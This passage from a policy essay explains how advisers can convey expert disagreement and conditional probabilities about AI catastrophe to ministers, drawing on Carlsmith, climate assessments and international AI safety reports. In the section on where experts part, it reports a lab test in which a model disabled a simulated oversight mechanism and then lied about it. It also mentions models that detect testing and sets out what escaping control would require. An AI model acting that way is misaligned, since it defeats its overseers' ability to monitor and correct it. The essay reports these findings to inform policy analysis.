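| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 35% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 2.6% |

Laying out the estimate this way lets people argue about the law one step at a time. Carlsmith is pessimistic about international coordination, and he points out that careful developers fall behind careless ones if safety is expensive. If the law covered only some of the world's developers, the fourth premise might stay at 65%, and the result would be 3.4%.

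The minister might understate the law's benefit by subtracting 2.6% from 5.1% and concluding that the law would cut the risk by 2.5 percentage points. The 5.1% is an unconditional estimate. Carlsmith allowed for the possibility of regulation when he chose his figures, so they already include some of the law's benefit. If he had thought there was an even chance of such a law, his 5.1% would be the average of 2.6% with it and 7.7% without it. The law would then cut the risk by 5.1 points, twice the minister's figure. Advisers can avoid this mistake by giving both conditional estimates from the start.

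The condition also needs careful wording. "What is the risk if a safety law passes?" sounds like a question about the law's effect, but governments tend to pass laws after something has frightened them. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and the law halves the risk either way. The estimated risk could still be higher if the law passes than if it doesn't, because its passage would suggest that AI is hard to control.

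| | Chance that the law passes | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to control | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| AI is hard to control | 90% | 20% | 10% |

The law passes almost only when AI is hard to control, so the risk is 9.1% given that it passes and 3.8% given that it doesn't. A forecaster could report both figures truthfully, and a minister could wrongly conclude that the law more than doubles the danger. The minister needs to know how the law would change the risk if the government passed it next year, before anyone knows how hard AI is to control. In that case, the risk is 5.5% with the law and 11% without it.

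### Objections to long chains

Multiplying many steps can make an estimate too low. People are reluctant to call anything almost certain, and someone who never goes above 90% will give a chain of ten near-certain steps at most a 35% chance. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they judge the later ones. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions, the final loss of control might look much more likely than it does now. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems, which AI safety researchers call the "multiple stage fallacy". He also notes that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, and would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for that.

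As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also produced an estimate of about 5%. He admits this is weak reassurance, because he already had the six-premise answer in mind. Using fewer premises can also hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. The review suggests asking instead what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and reports a similar concern from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The choice can matter a great deal. If three things must go right and each has an 80% chance, which sounds comfortable, the chance that at least one fails is 49%. Neither list is the natural one, so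 an official who receives one could reasonably ask an adviser to attempt the other.

Another criticism is that Carlsmith gives each premise a single probability. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, argues that this hides how far the true figure might be from the estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the real chance of each is either 10% or 90%, but nobody knows which. Treating each as 50% gives a total risk of 12.5%, but no combination of the possible values produces that figure.

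| Steps that turn out to have a 90% chance | Share of possible worlds | Risk in those worlds |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 in 8 | 73% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

In half of these worlds the risk is below 1%, because one or two low steps are enough to pull the whole product down.

The essay applies this idea to answers from 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated versions of Carlsmith's steps, assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Multiplying their average answers gives 18.7%. In the essay's model, which accounts for the spread of answers, the headline figure is 1.6% and the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

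An official shouldn't just replace 18.7% with 1.6%. In the example above, the average risk over all eight possible worlds is 12.5%, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the one dangerous world. The 1.6% looks like a typical value, not the average that a finance ministry needs. The spread matters more for deciding what to research. The essay recommends finding out which kind of world we live in, for example by studying whether making AI safe will be easy. Its result depends on the danger being a series of steps that must all happen, as the essay acknowledges, and the objection about direction challenges that assumption.

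The essay also points out a condition that is lost when two estimates are compared. The Future Fund put the risk at 15%, three times Carlsmith's original figure, but its estimate had no 2070 deadline and assumed that AGI had been built. Taking Carlsmith's first premise as given raises his figure to 7.9%, so about half of the apparent threefold disagreement comes from comparing answers to different questions.

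### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists long argued over whether to attach probabilities to possible futures. For its 2001 report, the IPCC used 40 scenarios of twenty-first-century greenhouse-gas emissions, which researchers had built with six computer models. The scenarios differed in their assumptions about population, technology and economic growth, and none included new policies to limit climate change. The panel projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100 without saying whether 5.8 °C was as likely as 3 °C. The scenarios' creators held that nobody could say how likely each scenario was.

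The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001) that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Two of the scenario builders, Grubler and Nakicenovic, replied that July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

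Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) report in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* that supporters of probabilities warned that if experts gave none, decision makers would supply their own for political reasons. Lempert and colleagues replied that decision makers find a probability most credible when it fits their existing values and priorities. The negotiators in Paris in 2015 kept closer to their own views than to the models' forecasts, which is some evidence for that reply. But it doesn't show that officials do better without probabilities.

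Analysts normally estimate how likely each future is and then choose the best policy given those probabilities. Lempert and colleagues proposed starting with the policies instead, finding the futures in which each does badly, and only then asking how likely those futures would have to be to change the choice. In one study of emissions cuts, the best near-term strategy depended mainly on whether climate damage would be severe and whether the climate would be highly variable, so policymakers needed probabilities for only those two uncertainties.

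Analysts using this method still have to choose which policies and futures to examine, and Lempert and colleagues accept that these choices are subjective. They also think ordinary probabilities are probably more useful when few measures guard against several dangers at once. Open release of AI models seems to be such a case, because the measures that help against one danger worsen another.

### Four futures, all "plausible"

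On AI, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, sided with the scenario builders. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four futures for policymakers.

| Scenario | What the best AI systems can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help |
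| Progress slows | Clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in mental tasks, and pursue broad goals on their own |

They call all four scenarios plausible and assign no probabilities, because the uncertainty makes it difficult to do so accurately. The experts they consulted expected performance in 2030 to be in line with the two middle scenarios, although they thought a wide range was possible. That information appears in a short chapter near the end. The executive summary states only that the experts' views fit the conclusion that none of the scenarios can be discounted, so a minister who reads only the summary might give each scenario a 25% chance.

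Without probabilities, a set of scenarios also can't show how new evidence changes the likelihood of each one. The OECD analysis uses information up to October 2025. In spring 2026, the length of software task that the best AI system could complete 80% of the time rose from 1.5 hours to just over three hours, according to tests by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities. One series of tests can't rule out a plateau that begins in 2027, but it should make a stall at the level of late 2025 less likely. By contrast, *Preparing for the age of AI*, published in August 2026 by the German appliedAI Institute, gave a 5% chance of a plateau over the next three years. Readers can dispute that estimate, and the institute can revise it.

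*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also draws on the OECD's research. GO-Science, the British government's science office, uses scenarios too. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* says they "are not predictions" and offers them as a shared basis for testing policies across departments. Scenarios without probabilities work well for this, since a department can check whether its plans for schools or benefits would survive each one. They are harder to use when a measure pays off in only one future. Suppose an emergency unit would cost £200 million, save £4 billion if progress accelerates and save nothing otherwise. It is worth funding if the chance of acceleration is above 5%, but a minister told only that acceleration is "plausible" can't judge whether it is.

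### The panel's missing "if"

Readers sometimes overlook a condition that forecasters have stated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its expert panel in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

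The panel first estimated the chance that more than half its members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median estimate was 80%. The panel then estimated when this would happen, if it did. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. An official can multiply each of those chances by 80% to get the chance without that condition.

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Chance with no condition |
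|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Without the condition, the chance by 2050 is only 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50 ÷ 80), which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If the chance rises steadily between those years, the unconditional median is about 2057. This is approximate because it combines the median answers to two questions, and the institute didn't ask anyone for an unconditional date.

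The institute dropped the condition from its heading, which gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but stated it correctly in the text below. The seven-year error may not matter much to a minister, but it would have been far larger if the experts had been more doubtful. If they had given AGI a 55% chance before 2100 and kept the same dates, the unconditional median would fall well after 2065. If they had given it less than 50%, there would be no median year this century. A government that needs a decade or more to prepare should pay more attention to the 20% chance by 2039 than to the median.

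### Forecasts that change when officials act

Carlsmith expects governments and companies to respond to accidents, as countries such as the United States did when they used less nuclear power after nuclear accidents. He also thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more nuclear weapons by 2021 than the world had. An estimate of AI catastrophe therefore depends partly on how frightened people become, and the estimate itself may frighten them. Some of the worried forecasters in the 2023 study lowered their figures because governments had started to take AI seriously.

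An adviser may have no correct number to give when the estimate itself affects policy. Suppose the risk is 10% without a safety law and 4% with one, and the government will pass the law only if its advisers put the risk above 5%. Any figure above 5% will be too high, because the law will pass and reduce the risk to 4%. Any other figure will be too low, because the law won't pass and the risk will stay at 10%. Real governments don't follow such a strict rule, so there may be a figure that correctly allows for their reaction, but to find it the adviser would have to forecast the minister's behaviour and then report that forecast to the minister. The adviser can instead give both estimates, 10% without the law and 4% with it, which stay true whatever the minister decides.

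Conditional estimates are harder to check afterwards. If the government passes the law, nobody will learn whether the 10% estimate for a world without it was right. If no disaster follows, critics may say the warning was exaggerated, even though the law may have prevented one. Advisers who wrote down both figures beforehand can at least show that they expected the law to reduce the risk.

Warnings can also increase the danger. A government told that a rival will soon have extremely powerful AI might relax its own safety rules to keep up. An adviser who gives a date for AGI should consider how the listener is likely to respond.

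### The same claim written both ways

Here is Carlsmith's 2021 estimate as an unconditional statement:

> There is about a 5% chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

The second version uses the invented effects of the testing law, and the assumption that there was an even chance of passing it:

> Companies may learn to build AI systems that make their own plans and outdo the best people at tasks such as hacking. If they do, we think there is about a 12% chance that such systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070 if you don't pass the testing law, and about a 4% chance if you do. We are least sure how much the law would achieve.

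The two versions are consistent. The average of 12% and 4% is 8%, and multiplying that by the 65% chance that companies learn to build such systems gives about 5%. The first version is enough for a country with no AI developers, because its laws would change little and it only has to decide how much to spend on preparing. A minister who can pass the law needs the second, because the first doesn't show that passing it would make any difference. If an aide shortens the second version for a speech, "the law would cut the risk by about two-thirds" keeps more of the advice than "a 12% risk".

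## The International AI Safety Report and disagreement without a consensus figure

Carlsmith's list of premises shows a minister how one person reasons. Ministers more often want to know what specialists in general think, but specialists disagree about AI catastrophe. The International AI Safety Report is the largest official attempt to describe their disagreement.

World leaders asked for the International AI Safety Report at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and his teams published an interim edition in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Just over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, ran the secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who commented on drafts but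 could not change them. At the IPCC, by contrast, delegates negotiate the summary line by line.

In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio described the interim edition's 26 senior advisers as having "a wide diversity of views and backgrounds". The senior advisers in 2026 include Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks governments shouldn't base policy on probability estimates such as Hinton's 10% to 20%. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group. A disclaimer states that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any of them, or of Bengio. Hinton and Narayanan could hardly have agreed on a probability, but both could accept an accurate account of how much experts disagree.

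### Three editions and no probability

In 2024 the experts did not all agree on how likely extreme risks were, including loss of control over AI, according to The Independent's *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*. Computer Weekly reported that opinions also differed on the risks of large-scale unemployment and AI-enabled terrorism.

The 2025 report was more specific and described three groups of experts. Some thought loss of control within the next several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm could be so great. Experts also differed on timing, with some thinking the most severe risks were decades away, according to a passage quoted in ACS's *Experts warn of AI dangers in major new report*.

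In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They give no probability or time frame, and write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to merit attention given how severe it could be.

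The later edition no longer treats the experts who thought loss of control was likely as a separate group. A minister comparing the two editions might conclude that these experts had become less worried, although the later edition may simply have merged two groups.

The two remaining groups also overlap. "Likely enough to merit attention" depends on how bad the outcome is as well as how probable. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 0.5% could call it implausible, or say that even 0.5% merits attention when humanity's future is at stake. The "merit attention" group could include people who say 1% and people who say 50%.

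In the 2026 edition, neither the introduction nor the chapter on loss of control ties "likely" or "plausible" to a numerical range, whereas the IPCC and the intelligence agencies do this for some of their terms. Bengio and colleagues also don't explain why they give no probability. They come closest to an explanation when they call the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous" and list better estimates of uncertainty among the missing evidence. They don't object to numbers in general, since the same edition includes forecasts of AI capabilities made with the Forecasting Research Institute.

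Leaving out the probability is defensible, because nobody has a good way to calculate one. But according to the executive summary, governments started the report so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of each risk. The report describes how severe loss of control could be but leaves officials to guess how likely it is.

### Where the experts part

In the most useful part of the 2026 chapter, Bengio and colleagues trace the split to disagreements about how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave, and where people will use it.

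To escape control, a system would need to hide what it is doing, carry out long plans and resist attempts to stop it. In laboratory tests, a model told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. But 2025 systems consistently failed at longer tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power for copies of themselves. Experts who expect the length of tasks AI can complete to keep doubling will worry more than those who expect that growth to stop.

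A capable system would also have to act against the people running it. Researchers trained one AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old location because it had learned the wrong goal. It is harder to test whether a much more capable system would pursue a wrong goal against human resistance. Some models now detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour during tests may not show how they would behave elsewhere.

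Finally, somebody has to give the system the opportunity to do damage. A chatbot that answers customers' questions can do far less damage than a system that can spend money or run part of a power grid. Companies may give AI systems more access than is wise if their competitors are doing so.

The next table uses invented figures to show how these disagreements combine for two experts. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened.

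| Step, by 2050 | Worried expert | Doubtful expert | How many times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough to escape control | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Such systems act against the people running them | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| People give them enough access to succeed | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| All three | 20% | 0.5% | 40 |

The two experts' totals differ 40-fold because their estimates differ fourfold on AI progress and tenfold on how capable systems would behave, while they agree on access. If rapid progress persuaded the doubtful expert to raise her 20% estimate to 80%, her total would rise from 0.5% to 2%, still a tenth of the other expert's. Research on how capable systems behave would do more to settle their disagreement. Real experts might disagree mainly about access, and then the minister would need different research, or none, since the government sets some of the access rules.

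The 2026 edition uses evidence from before December 2025, so it leaves out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which is relevant to all three disagreements.

### Ranges, counts, camps and dissents

Suppose ten experts answer the same precise question about loss of control with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%. An adviser could report these answers in several ways.

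| Form | What the minister reads | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | "Expert opinion varies greatly" | The size of the gap |
| Median | "3%" | Nobody said 3%, and four people said at least 10% |
| Range | "0.1% to 30%" | Whether one expert or five are near each end |
| Count | "Four say under 1%, two say 1% to 5%, and four say 10% or more" | The reasons |
| Camps | "Those who expect AI to resist control say 10% or more, and those who don't say under 1%" | The two people in between |
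| Dissent | "Six of us say 5% or less. Four say 10% or more, because they expect AI to resist control" | Why the six disagree |

An adviser can give the count and the reasons in two sentences, which help the minister more than any single row. The camps are useful only if the adviser has asked what divides the experts. The forecasters who spent weeks arguing in pairs in 2023 could describe each other's reasons accurately, so experts can supply this information if asked.

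American intelligence agencies have long recorded dissent. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, most agencies judged that Baghdad was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed and explained why in a separate passage. The Energy Department agreed with the overall judgement but doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium.

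The public version that month reported that most specialists thought the tubes were for enrichment, but "some" believed they were probably for conventional weapons. It didn't mention that the doubters included the Energy Department, which had the government's main experts on enrichment and turned out to be right. The number of dissenters alone would not have shown their expertise. A note on AI should therefore give both, particularly if the people who study a system's behaviour disagree with the people who study its economics.

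### The sea-level range of 2007

The IPCC's 2007 report shows how a group can agree on a figure by leaving out what its members can't agree on. It projected that sea level would be 18 to 59 cm higher in the 2090s than at the end of the twentieth century, depending on emissions. The 2001 report's range for 2100 had gone up to 88 cm, so the danger seemed to have shrunk.

The new range excluded any future speeding-up of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because the models couldn't yet simulate it. The summary stated this and added that faster flow might raise the upper figures by 10 to 20 cm, that larger rises could not be excluded, and that scientists understood the ice too poorly to give an upper limit. But the table gave 59 cm, and an engineer who copied that number into a sea wall plan would have left out the faster flow. Earlier that year Stefan Rahmstorf, a German oceanographer,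 had used the past relationship between temperature and sea level to project a rise of 50 to 140 cm by 2100.

In September 2007 Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised the panel in a *Science* article, *The Limits of Consensus*. They argued that the search for consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, which scientists could quantify, and away from extreme ones, which they understood less well. They also argued that policymakers would anchor on any published number. Governments, in their view, now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than further proof of agreement.

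The IPCC's scientists could fairly reply that they had no sound basis for a higher number and had warned readers about the omission. The critics' point was that readers pay less attention to a warning in words than to a range in a table. The panel's 2021 report projected a likely sea-level rise of about 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100 under very high emissions, and stated separately, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out.

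Advisers on AI could likewise report what most of the group accepts, then describe the worst outcome that some members take seriously, with a figure and the reason the others reject it. If they left out loss of control because they couldn't agree, they would repeat the mistake of 2007.

### How readers react to experts who disagree

Groups have a practical reason to hide their disagreements. The psychologist Michael Smithson found in 1999 that people prefer sources who agree on a vague estimate to sources who give precise but conflicting ones, and trust them more. A minister would probably rather hear two advisers both say that the chance of a disaster is between 1% and 9% than hear one say 1% and the other 9%, even though the lowest and highest figures are the same.

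Professionals react to conflict too, but less predictably. Laure Cabantous and three colleagues (2011) asked American insurers to price cover for floods, hurricanes and house fires. Some learned that experts agreed on a range of probabilities, and others that each expert group had given a different exact figure. The insurers charged more in both cases than when the probability was known. For floods and hurricanes, they charged more when experts disagreed than when experts agreed on a range, but for fires they charged less. An AI catastrophe is more like a hurricane than a house fire because the losses would come all at once, but this is weak evidence for how a minister would respond.

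The two meetings should also lead the minister to ask different questions. If both advisers say 1% to 9%, each is unsure, and more research might help them. If one confidently says 1% and the other confidently says 9%, at least one is wrong, and the minister needs to know why they disagree. Combining their estimates into a shared range makes the advice easier to accept but hides the disagreement.

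An account of a dispute can also exaggerate it. In experiments that Derek Koehler, a Canadian psychologist, published in 2016, readers saw how many experts on a panel took each side of a question. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. The comments made those readers see less agreement, even when nearly all the experts agreed, and made them less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The word "unlikely" can also make readers see less agreement. If an adviser quotes Hinton and Narayanan side by side, the minister may remember experts as evenly split even if they are not.

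Giving a range can also increase trust. Howe, MacInnis and Krosnick showed 1,174 Americans predictions of sea-level rise. Those who saw both the best and the worst case trusted the scientists more than those who saw a single prediction, while adding only the worst case didn't help. The advantage of the full range disappeared when the text added that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. The experiment tested the public, not officials, but most honest statements about AI risk have to include a similar caveat, so a range probably won't win advisers much trust.

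### The UN panel's floor

Since July 2026 governments have had a second international assessment, from a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) sets out the panel's mandate, which includes documenting scientific consensus and disagreements. The report describes itself as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full.

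The panel records no disagreement about loss of control. It warns that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and that no one can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It gives no probability, doesn't mention that some experts consider the danger implausible, and doesn't include loss of control in its examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions. Bengio chaired both assessments, only five months apart, but an official would learn about the disagreement among experts from only one of them.

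Ressa told reporters at the United Nations launch that forty scientists who have to agree don't drift towards the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings took the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) also reports that the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding.

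A floor is useful to a minister who wants to know what nobody on the panel disputes. But it leaves out the worst outcomes that some members fear, which is what Oppenheimer and his colleagues complained about in 2007. Officials who read the text without hearing Ressa might not realise that it is a minimum.

Consensus doesn't always make a text more cautious. The panel's outline of AI's possible future goes from larger models in the short term to self-improving systems and "exponential acceleration" in the long term. It includes no scenario in which progress stalls. At the launch, Bengio told reporters that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, although he saw no evidence for it.

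The panel does much better on the economy. It reports forecasts of AI's effect that range from less than 1% extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output in one scenario where machines do nearly all the work. It also cites a survey on why forecasters disagree. The median economist expected American productivity to grow by 1.2% a year to 2030, or by 1.9% to 2% if AI advanced rapidly. The economists' forecasts mostly didn't converge when they all assumed the same speed of AI progress, so the panel concludes that the disagreement is less about how fast AI will improve than about how labour markets will absorb it.

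Bengio gave reporters a different explanation on the same day, saying economists usually disagree because they have different expectations of how AI will develop. A minister would consult different experts depending on which explanation they accepted. The survey's result counts against Bengio's explanation, and the same method would work for loss of control. Researchers would ask experts to estimate the risk if AI can do nearly all human work by 2040, and again if progress stalls. If the estimates still differed widely in both cases, better forecasts of AI progress wouldn't settle the dispute.

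### A paragraph for the minister

An adviser can combine the count, the reasons and the evidence that would change minds in one paragraph:

> Specialists disagree about whether AI systems could permanently escape human control, and no single figure represents their views. The best estimates we have are for a worse outcome, human extinction caused by AI by 2100. When researchers asked 29 AI experts in 2022, a quarter put the chance at 0.25% or less and a quarter at 12% or more. They were volunteers, so experts as a whole may think the risk is higher or lower. Specialists disagree about how capable AI will become, whether capable systems would act against the people running them, and how much access people will give them. We would learn more about how these systems behave from independent tests and full reports of incidents. You can limit their access now by deciding which public services AI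 may run without a person able to stop it.

Critics could accuse this paragraph of false balance, or giving a weak position the same standing as a strong one. Newspapers did this for years with climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied coverage in four leading American papers from 1988 to 2002 and found that about 53% of the sampled articles gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, although scientists had by then largely agreed that humans were contributing.

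A phrase such as "some experts think this and others think that" invites the same mistake because it doesn't show how many experts are on each side. The paragraph avoids this by reporting a count, but the count comes from only 29 people, and the larger surveys don't settle whether the worried experts are a small minority or a majority. Until that is settled, the adviser has no good grounds for telling the minister that either side is marginal.

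The paragraph could also fairly be criticised for the opposite fault, false consensus, because it makes the experts appear to agree on what divides them when the three causes come from a single report. Some experts would say that the real division is over whether a long theoretical argument should count as evidence at all, as the worried and sceptical forecasters found in 2023. An adviser with room for another sentence should add this view.

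Bengio's teams could answer both charges by asking their own contributors. More than 100 experts helped with the 2026 edition, including people whose views differ as much as Hinton's and Narayanan's. Each could anonymously give a probability, with a reason, for one defined event by one date, and the report could include every answer. Narayanan might well refuse, and the number of refusals would be worth publishing too. The contributors aren't a random sample of experts, and journalists would certainly put the average in a headline, which is a real drawback. Still, officials would see how wide a range of opinion "varies greatly" covers, at least among the people who approved the phrase or let it pass.

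The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could do this with its 40 members. Its next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.
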